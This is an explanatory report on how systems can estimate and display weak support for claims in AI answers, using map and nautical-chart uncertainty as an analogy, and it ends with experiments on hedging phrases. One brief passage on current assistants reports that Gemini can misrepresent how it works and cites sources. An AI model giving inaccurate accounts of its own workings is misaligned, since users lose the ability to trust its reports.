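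Meanwhile, the rules for ECDIS are moving towards having the software use the grades. The IHO's *20th Meeting of the Data Quality Working Group (DQWG)* (2025) notes that ECDIS built to the new performance standard must account for the accuracy of the data in its alarms and route checks, even with older charts. Such a system could warn a ship's crew about a route 400 metres from a reef in a C zone, even if nobody had looked at the grade. The details are unfinished, and at the September 2025 meeting the IHO's experts agreed to consider how the display should account for errors in the data, beginning with better guidance for chart makers. World Ports' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a committee of the International Maritime Organization finalised draft guidance for introducing the new systems.

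UNH/CCOM is developing displays that show the navigator a similar calculation. One draws a band around the planned route, as wide as the position error in each zone, and circles any depth that could be too shallow after the software subtracts the depth error. Another draws the danger zone around each hazard instead. The researchers plan to test both with professional mariners. They note that a search distance smaller than the real error misses hazards, while a larger one produces false warnings that tire the crew. Too many warnings can lead to a silent alarm like the Kea Trader's.

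Automatic checks also depend on the grades that chart makers supply. The IHO's 2012 report cites earlier research which found that hydrographic offices graded old surveys in considerably different ways, so two zones with the same grade may not be equally reliable. Software also can't allow for errors in areas graded U (unassessed), because nobody has estimated them. ECC's *CATZOC vs ENC Usage Bands* (2025), an analysis by a Norwegian electronic chart company, found that 60 of 74 chart producers used grade U on their most detailed charts. Some of these areas are harmless, because the rules assign U to any quality zone that extends over land. ECC thinks the use of meaningful grades is gradually improving.

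## Can a system tell where a model's support is thin?

A survey's margin of error can be calculated with a standard formula. If 40 percent of 400 randomly chosen residents have asthma, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The formula covers only error from random sampling. No such formula exists for a sentence from a language model, so a system has to estimate how well supported the sentence is, and that estimate may be wrong.

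Researchers make this estimate in six main ways:

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write these words | The model's probabilities |
| Asking the model | The confidence the model states | Only the model's replies |
| Sampling | How far repeated answers agree | Many replies to each question |
| Reading activations | Internal patterns that accompany right or wrong answers | Full access to the model |
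| Checking documents | Whether a source backs the claim | A good collection of sources |
| Searching training data | Whether the words or names occur in the training text | The training data |

Document checks and training-data searches look for evidence. The other methods examine the model, on the assumption that its behaviour reflects how good the evidence was.

### Two ways to grade a confidence score

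A useful score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Suppose three right answers score 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers score 70 and 50. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

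Calibration error measures whether the scores match how often the answers are right. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |average confidence in group *b* − share correct in group *b*|

where *n_b* is the number of answers in the group and *n* the total. If a model attaches 90 percent to 60 answers and gets 45 right (75 percent), and attaches 60 percent to 40 answers and gets 24 right (60 percent), the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. The result depends on how many groups there are: ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use ten, while *Pinocchio* (2026) uses fifteen.

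A method can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score changes the calibration but not the AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and attaches 70 percent to every answer has no calibration error, but its scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports several methods that ranked answers passably, with AUROCs of up to 0.72, but had calibration errors above 50 points. Ranking matters more for highlighting the weakest claims, and calibration matters more for displaying a figure such as "80 percent sure".

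Both measures test whether a score predicts errors, which is not quite the same as detecting thin support. If a model guesses a date without any basis and happens to be right, a low score counts against the method, even though a warning would have been justified.

### Token probabilities

Scores based on the model's own probabilities take the least extra computation, because the model already calculates those probabilities. For their experiment with shaded words, Villavicencio and colleagues removed punctuation and then averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities within each word. If "un", "certain" and "ty" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.71, and the word gets an uncertainty score of 0.29.

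Such a score mixes doubt about wording with doubt about fact. After "The bridge", a model may divide its probability between "opened", "was built" and "dates from", although all three can lead to the same year. Every such choice lowers the probability of the whole answer. Each probability is also conditional on the earlier words, so if a model invents a surname for the bridge's engineer, the surname may get a high probability the next time it appears because it is already in the text.

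Wrong answers can also have very high probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model had given a probability of at least 95 percent. How widely the model spread the remaining probability over other tokens still helped somewhat to identify the wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B.

A high probability can mean opposite things within one model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. A high probability for the answer was a sign that the 8-billion-parameter model was correct when it answered directly, but a sign of error when it reasoned first. Outsiders often can't use this method because token probabilities are not available for some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

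### Asking the model how sure it is

Anyone can ask a model for its confidence in an answer. A common method is to show the model the question and its answer, then ask for the probability that the answer is correct.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on 539 clear questions with one right answer each. For GPT-4.1, asking the model worked best, with an AUROC of 0.921 against 0.794 for the runner-up, though GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the questions wrong. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, asking was the worst method, at 0.691. In a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, measures of agreement between repeated answers ranked the answers better than asking did.

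ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Some questions called for calculation or for picturing a physical scene. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Someone who picks among four options at random and states 25 percent each time can expect 0.1875.

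Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. This was close to the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and giving honest probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either near 25 percent or above 80 percent.

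The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not rank models on self-knowledge alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, its score would have been about 0.143. Its actual score was lower, at 0.103, which shows that its confidence was higher on average when its answers were correct.

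On the questions whose answers nobody could know, the better models mostly stated 25 percent confidence but were right far more often than that. The researchers count this as underconfidence, but the right options may instead have been easier to guess than intended. In that case, 25 percent fairly described the models' evidence, even though it understated their accuracy.

Stated confidence is less reliable elsewhere. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, among others. The models usually reported less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers was often still high. In one setting, DeepSeek V3.2's average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

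### Ten answers to one question

A model that is guessing will often guess differently each time. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Have the model answer the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
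2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1931" and "It was built in 1931" form one group. A second language model or a smaller program makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a user asks, "When was the town's bridge built?" and ten samples give three different years:

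| Year | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1928 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39.

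Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it ignores differences in wording. In the 2024 experiments, on models such as LLaMA 2 that are now far out of date, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact words. However, the grouping can go wrong. When asked what date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 gave 1 October 1998 in some answers and only 1998 in others. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

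### The same wrong date ten times

Now suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but a local website misprinted the year as 1934 and other sites copied it. A model trained on those pages may answer 1934 ten times out of ten. The entropy is then 0, as it would be for ten correct answers.

Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would show more precisely how often the model writes 1934, but would reveal nothing more about when the bridge opened. The samples are drawn from the model's possible answers, not from records of the bridge, so ordinary statistics describe only the sampling error in estimating how often the model gives each answer.

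Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples all meant the same as the model's standard answer. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. The more informative finding is that as models grew, varying errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. The errors that remain in a better model may therefore be harder to catch by sampling.

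Unanimous wrong answers are common in some settings. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) had three small models answer questions about financial data and sampled eight further replies to each question. For Qwen3-8B, the samples were unanimous on 82 percent of answers, and nearly a quarter of those were wrong, or 19 percent of all its answers. The latter figure was 5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, partly because its samples agreed much less often. On a second set of financial questions, it was 4 to 7 percent for all three models.

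Reasoning before the answer seems to make errors more uniform. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

*C* = Σ *n_a*(*n_a* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n_a* the number that give a particular wrong answer. If the bridge in the table had really opened in 1928, there would be nine wrong answers, six of one kind and three of another, and *C* would be (30 + 6) / 72, or 0.5.

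Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger model. Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half their samples right fell from 36.9 percent to 13.6 percent. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer mistakes, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose those that remain.

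Models do not always make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers can help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 percent of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pooled answers from groups of models and found that the benefit over a single model became more reliable as the models got stronger. But models trained on the same web pages could all have learned the misprinted date.

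Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and a program then has to compare up to 45 pairs of them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that reaches the same performance with 41 percent fewer samples on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small program to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, which avoids repeated sampling at the time of use. Because the program imitates semantic entropy, it is likely to miss consistent errors too.

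### Questions with several answers or none

Agreement between samples also means little when a question has several right answers. If someone asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model that knows both may answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, even though every answer is correct. Token probabilities have the same problem, since the model divides its probability between the two answers.

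Vague questions can have the opposite effect. A user who asks when "the bridge" was built, without naming a town, may get a confident date because the model has settled on one famous bridge. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1 did not ask for clarification on any of 539 deliberately vague questions. The table gives GPT-4.1's AUROCs with three of the methods. In the last column, any response to a vague question counted as wrong unless it was a request for clarification.

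| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.722 | 0.629 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
| Asking for confidence | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 |

Asking a model for its confidence lost most of its advantage when the questions were less clear-cut. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, however, stated confidence lost little accuracy when vague questions were added, while agreement measures lost much of theirs. Stated confidence became the best of the five methods that the researchers could apply to these models. All five did worse when questions had several right answers. Most tests of detection methods use questions with a single right answer, so the methods are likely to do worse in ordinary conversations than in those tests.

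### Signs inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise which activations tend to precede errors. They collect answers they know to be right or wrong, record the activations behind each one, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart.

Probes catch some errors that sampling misses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a set of questions about common misconceptions, where models often repeat a popular mistake with confidence. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. Tan and colleagues also found that probes did much better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, although both methods did worse on these than on errors that vary between samples.

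However, new questions may not resemble the examples a probe was trained on. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.69 and 0.79. Adding a second probe, which read the activations of another model given the same answer, raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.88.

Other researchers look for parts of the activations with a recognisable meaning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they found some features that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features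 distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names of basketball players, films, cities and songs.

These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in a small Gemma model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. They then searched for signs of coming errors and found another feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

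Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features makes the model reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name activates a "known entity" feature, which switches off that default. The mechanism can misfire when the model has learned a person's name but little else about them. The same could happen with the bridge question if the town is famous but its bridge is not, since the model might recognise the town without knowing the date.

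These methods require access to the model's internals, which for most commercial models only the developer has. Understanding a single case is also slow. Anthropic reported that tracing the mechanisms behind a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### Checking claims against documents

A document check splits the answer into claims, searches for relevant passages, and judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This can catch an error even when the model repeats it consistently, such as when the model writes 1934 ten times but a council record gives 1931.

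The result depends on which documents the search finds. If it finds only the pages that copied the misprint, the check will confirm the wrong year, and five copies will look like five independent sources. If the bridge is too obscure for any page to mention, the check will find no support even for a correct date. The program that compares claims with passages can also misjudge whether a passage supports a claim. For example, it may accept "The present bridge replaced one built in 1934" as support for the claim that the present bridge dates from 1934.

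*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that medical systems compose answers from a pre-approved set of sources. Readers can then see where a statement comes from, and the system can decline to answer when the sources contain no evidence. This reduces the risk of copying mistakes but increases the number of questions for which the system finds no evidence.

A system that checks a claim against documents can report "contradicted", "sources disagree" and "nothing found" as separate results, but it loses the distinction if it combines them into one percentage.

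### Searching the training data

For a few models, the training text is public, so it is possible to search it for traces of an answer. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models, offers a tool for this. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
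2. It keeps those made up of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and documents that appear twice.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the topic of the question and answer.

The training data for the largest OLMo model the tool covered contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the developers sorted the text in advance, much as an index is sorted alphabetically. Tracing an answer of about 460 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average.

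Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that a claim is true. The words "was built in 1931" may come from a page about another bridge, or from one that calls the date a myth. A missing match is also weak evidence that a fact is absent from the training text, which may state it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that exact matching is fragile. When researchers renamed the variables in code snippets, OLMoTrace could still trace very short snippets but often failed to rank the true source first for longer ones.

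Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often phrases from questions and answers occurred in the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training data. Models tended to do better on questions whose phrases were common in the data, but using the counts to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of only about 0.6, and token probabilities alone did better. Combining the two gave modest gains. Answers that occurred extremely often in the data were frequently wrong, perhaps because the model was falling back on stock phrases.

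Counting pairs of names comes closer to measuring support for a particular claim. As the model writes each sentence, *QuCo-RAG* (2025) extracts the names the sentence connects, such as a bridge and its engineer, and counts how often they appear near each other in the training data. If they never do, it searches for documents and has the model rewrite the sentence. The method treats a count of zero as a strong warning but does not treat a higher count as proof, since a text may mention both names without connecting them the way the model did.

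### Long answers

Most of these tests use short answers with one fact each, while a typical chatbot answer contains many. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A single score for the whole answer would not show which claims to doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to this case in 2024. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They treated disagreement between these answers and the original claim as a warning. The method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether they were true. But even with one question per claim, checking an answer with 30 claims would take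 90 extra replies.

Claims that are sound individually can also fit together badly. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people marked whatever seemed doubtful in long answers from Qwen3-8B, and they marked words, sentences, passages and connections between statements. One participant wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Both statements might be true if they refer to different things, but a method that scores each claim separately can't determine whether they do.

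False alarms become a serious problem when most claims are right. Suppose a system checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. With an AUROC of about 0.83, it might flag 70 percent of the wrong claims and 20 percent of the right ones. That would give 35 justified warnings and 190 false ones, so about five out of six flagged claims would be correct. A stricter cut-off might flag 24 percent of the wrong claims and 2 percent of the right ones. That would give 12 justified warnings and 19 false ones, but leave 38 wrong claims unflagged.

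## How could the methods of maps be carried over to a written answer?

A system that can estimate which parts of an answer are poorly supported still needs a way to show them. The table illustrates six ways to answer a user who asks when the town's bridge opened. Each adapts a technique that mapmakers use for missing or uncertain data, and none has been tested. All six are based on the same invented evidence, in which the system was sampled ten times and gave 1931 six times, 1934 three times and 1928 once. A web search found only one page with a date, which gave 1931 without citing a source.

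| Form | Map technique | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stated gap | Blank district, with "no data" in the legend | "I don't have a reliable year for the opening." |
| Marked date | Overlay | "The bridge opened in **1931**." (Bold type stands here for a dotted underline.) |
| Coarser date | Suppression | "The bridge opened around 1930." |
| Competing dates | Pixel map | "Ten attempts at this question gave 1931 (six times), 1934 (three) and 1928 (once)." |
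| Source panel | Diagram of past surveys on a sea chart | "The bridge opened in 1931." A panel adds: "Town website: one page, no source given. Local newspaper: online from 1950. Council minutes: not online." |
| Checklist | Outlines of all districts, including those without data | "Opening year: 1931. Start of construction: not found. Designer: not found. Record from the time: not found." |

### Leaving the date out or marking it

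A district left blank on a map is visible because it has a border. A sentence without a date has nothing to mark the gap, so the answer has to state that the date is missing. This statement takes few words and needs no legend, but it leaves out the model's best guess, which may be right.

The wording also has to fit the detection method. If sampled answers disagree or the model's stated confidence is low, "I don't have a reliable year" is justified. "I found no year" would be untrue here, because the search found a page that gives 1931.

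Underlining an uncertain date keeps it in the answer without adding words, but readers have to learn what the underline means. The system also needs a confidence score for the date alone, which can come from token probabilities or repeated answers. The designer then has to decide how low the score must be for the underline to appear.

A plain underline shows that the date is doubtful but not how doubtful. Some map symbols show both the value and the size of the doubt. Ma and colleagues describe one from 1992, in which the angle of a short line gives the value and a shaded arc gives its confidence interval. A written counterpart would be "1931, give or take three years", which adds five words and covers all ten samples.

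### Giving a coarser date or several dates

A value-suppressing palette uses fewer colours as uncertainty grows. A program could treat dates the same way, by choosing the narrowest phrase that covers a set share of the sampled answers:

| Share the phrase must cover | Years it has to include | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1931 | "in 1931" |
| 90% | 1931 to 1934 | "in the early 1930s" |
| 100% | 1928 to 1934 | "around 1930" |

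The coarser date needs no legend or extra words, but the reader can't tell why it is coarse. Someone who knows the exact year may also write "around 1930" because the year hardly matters in context. Rounding also may not make an answer look more careful. The 12 people who marked doubtful text for Mei and colleagues often distrusted highly specific details, but vague statements also raised doubts. The method works only for values with a coarser version. A date can become a decade and a street a district, but a designer's name can only become "an engineer".

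Showing the competing dates is more useful to readers, who can then look for both 1931 and 1934 in an archive. This form needs repeated sampling, and readers may misread a count such as "six times" as six sources or a 60 percent chance that the bridge opened in 1931.

The list also gets long quickly. A pixel map can show dozens of draws for each region at a glance, but a reader has to go through written alternatives one at a time. Three versions of the town's history would fill pages, even though three dates fit in a sentence. RELIC, a research prototype that Mei and colleagues describe, uses the agreement between several long answers to help people assess the claims, so they don't have to compare everything themselves.

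If documents disagree about a date, a system can give the date from each, as in "The council gives 1931 and the museum gives 1934." The system has to check the documents but doesn't need repeated sampling, and the reader can judge the two sources.

### Describing the evidence

The source panel leaves the date unchanged and describes what the search covered. In the invented panel, the online newspaper archive begins 19 years after the supposed opening, so finding nothing there means little. To build such a panel, a system needs a document search and a catalogue of the places and periods each collection covers. The panel takes up more space than the answer, and readers may skip it, just as map readers may overlook a separate map of uncertainty.

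The checklist instead shows readers what to expect in an answer. A user who has never read about bridges may not expect the designer's name, and so won't notice if it's missing.

It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. Ben Shoshan and colleagues describe computational methods that build a profile of a population, then pick out features that are common in it but absent from one member. If most encyclopaedia articles about bridges name the designer, such a method could flag an answer that doesn't. But a list drawn from encyclopaedias might leave out the weight limit, which a lorry driver needs. Each item also requires its own check of the documents, and three lines of "not found" may distract a user who asked only for the year.

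If the model has learned a misprint and always answers 1934, a system that relies on sampling will report no gap, underline nothing, and give 1934 as an exact date with no alternatives. The panel and the checklist can still help, because they describe the documents. The panel might list five websites that give 1934 without a source, and the checklist would include "Record from the time: not found". But neither marks the date itself as doubtful, so the reader has to work out what the missing record implies.

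### What assistants show at the end of 2026

Some products attach the same warning to every answer. Google's chatbot, Gemini, has a permanent footnote, quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and can invent quotes and references. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. Asking the chatbot where a claim came from is therefore not a safe check.

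Like a note in a map's margin that some of the map may be wrong, these warnings don't identify which parts to doubt. Google varies its advice somewhat in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), many overviews on subjects where accuracy is critical tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. But this advice depends on the subject, not on how well each claim is supported, so it may appear with a well-supported medical claim but not with a poorly supported date for a bridge.

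Links to sources resemble a map's source panel, except that they show what the system found and not what is missing. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that a Sources button may appear below or within a Gemini answer and open a side panel of links. These may lead to content that is related to parts of the answer but is not necessarily the evidence for it. If an answer has no links, the button does not appear, which leaves an unlabelled blank that users would have to notice for themselves. Google replaced a visible list of sources under the answer with the button, according to Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025).

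Google Search has moved in the other direction. Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that more links would appear next to the text they relate to. For instance, an answer about a cycling trip might link to a touring guide beside the point about terrain. Desktop users can also hover over a link to see the name of the site or page. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Only the facts* that Google was making links more prominent again so that users could check facts.

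Readers can follow a link beside a date to check it, but the page may not support the date. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that even when ChatGPT provides sources, it can misunderstand them, mix details from different places or fill gaps with something plausible.

Gemini also had a feature that worked like an overlay. In October 2024, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a button that compared the statements in an answer with search results and coloured them:

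| Highlight | What Google Search had found |
|---|---|
| Green | Content likely to be similar to the statement |
| Orange | Content likely to be different, or nothing relevant |
| None | Too little information to evaluate the statement, or the statement was not meant as fact |

The colours merged cases that call for different responses. If 1931 turned orange, a council page might have given 1934, or the search might have found no page about the bridge. The user should compare sources in the first case and visit an archive in the second. A sentence without colour could be an opinion or a claim that the system could not check. Green did not prove a claim correct, because the matching pages could share a misprint.

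*Google Gemini*, Microsoft's analysis of the chatbot's design, describes a pop-up that explained the colours. But the check ran only if the user clicked the button, much as ships' officers have to switch on the reliability layer of a digital chart.

Google appears to have removed the feature. By October 2026, its help page on sources no longer mentioned it. Google's main help menu had dropped "double-check" from the page's title by April, though the New Zealand menu still included it in May. Google still advises users to double-check what Gemini writes about people. Its current help pages on Gemini's answers and sources don't describe any confidence label for individual statements.

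Two other companies offer a version of the competing dates that uses different models instead of repeated samples from one. gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, describes Council, a feature of Researcher, a Microsoft Copilot agent that writes long reports. A model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report, then another model summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Microsoft limits Council to members of an early-access programme. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers subscribers to its Max plans a similar feature, which queries three models and merges their outputs into one answer that shows agreements and differences (Castellano, *What is Model Council?*).

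Such comparisons can reveal an error that only one model makes, but not a misprint that all of them have learned. Microsoft's version also takes the longest to read because it keeps both complete reports.

Researcher's default feature, Critique, deals with gaps before the user sees the report. One model writes a draft, and a second checks it for completeness and for claims without reliable sources, then improves it. In a test with 100 research tasks, graded by GPT-5.2, the improved reports scored 3.33 points higher than single-model reports for breadth and depth, and 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy. The gains were significant in eight of ten subject areas. One exception was "Needle-in-a-Haystack", which, judging by its name, seems closest to a search for one obscure date.

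Critique therefore applies something like a checklist inside the system. The user gets a more complete report, but gauravanand does not mention a list of the items the second model looked for and could not fill.

Google Search sometimes omits its AI overview. In March 2025, Google wrote that it limits overviews on "data voids", such as uncommon searches for which the web has little good information. But overviews may also be absent for breaking news, for sensitive topics, or when they would add nothing to the ordinary results. In each case, the user sees links without a summary and can't tell why. Google could mark data voids with a line such as "We found too little reliable information for a summary".

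### Where the comparison fails

On a map of districts, the unit to mark is the district, but in text a designer has to choose whether to mark words, sentences or passages. Readers find this choice hard too. People in the study by Mei and colleagues hesitated over how much to highlight. One wanted to verify an entire paragraph because the background was unfamiliar, and another was not sure whether they were uncertain about a passage.

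The researchers' prototype, U-Lens, gathers doubtful content of different sizes into a prioritized list to inspect, with an explanation and possible next steps for each item. This makes long answers more manageable, but the list doesn't show which parts of the subject the answer omits. If a model leaves out a weakly supported sentence about an earlier bridge, there is no text to mark. A stated gap or a checklist could show the omission, but only if the system had already identified the earlier bridge as something to cover.

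Text also has few visual properties to spare. Ma and colleagues point out that maps already use position and area to show geography, which leaves fewer ways to show uncertainty. In text, bold already means emphasis, and underlined words look like links. Marking too much is also a problem. When every county on a map is equally uncertain, a two-variable colour scheme can use only one row of its palette, which may reduce contrast. Similarly, an answer with every claim underlined would be tiring to read and wouldn't show readers where to start checking.

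Maps usually have a legend, yet some people still misread the colours. A chat has no fixed place for a legend, so an explanation given once soon scrolls out of view. Colours and underlines may also disappear when someone copies the answer into an email. Wording such as "around 1930" survives copying, but it is vague, so one reader may allow for an error of one year and another for ten.

Finally, a mapmaker can draw the edges of a survey, but a model's gaps have no agreed boundaries. A model may name a bridge's designer when asked about the bridge, yet fail to name the bridge when asked about the designer. The gaps also change when a developer replaces the model or a user turns on web search.

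Nearby facts help little in filling gaps in a written answer. The seabed between two close depth measurements is usually at a similar depth, though the Nova Cura's reef shows how dangerous it can be to assume so. We can infer much less about the bridge from the opening dates of the town hall and the station. A source panel can therefore describe documents, which have places and dates, more reliably than it could describe what a model has learned about the town.

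## Do readers act on phrases such as "I'm not sure"?

A hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt, is the simplest signal to add to a written answer. Readers don't need a key to interpret it, and it stays with the text when the answer is copied. In experiments, hedges have made people rely less on AI answers. Relying less on them improves people's decisions only if enough of the hedged answers are wrong and readers can find better ones.

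### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided. Participants could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search engine:

- One group saw the answers without hedges.
- For another group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
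- For the last group, half the answers began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The researchers collected the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and selected the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. They chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
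|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Searched the internet themselves | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

In the first four rows, the group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the group with impersonal hedges did not. People without AI were the most accurate, because nearly all of them did their own searches and the AI was wrong half the time. They were also faster, averaging 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

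People in the first-person group also reported doing their own internet search more often for hedged answers (34.1 percent) than for unhedged ones (23.0 percent). They reported using the AI's answer less often when it was hedged (57.4 percent) than when it was not (73.2 percent). But the researchers found no evidence that hedges led people to click more often on the sources linked in the answer.

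Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong AI answers separately. Their figures give a rough measure of discrimination:

| Answers | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
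| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

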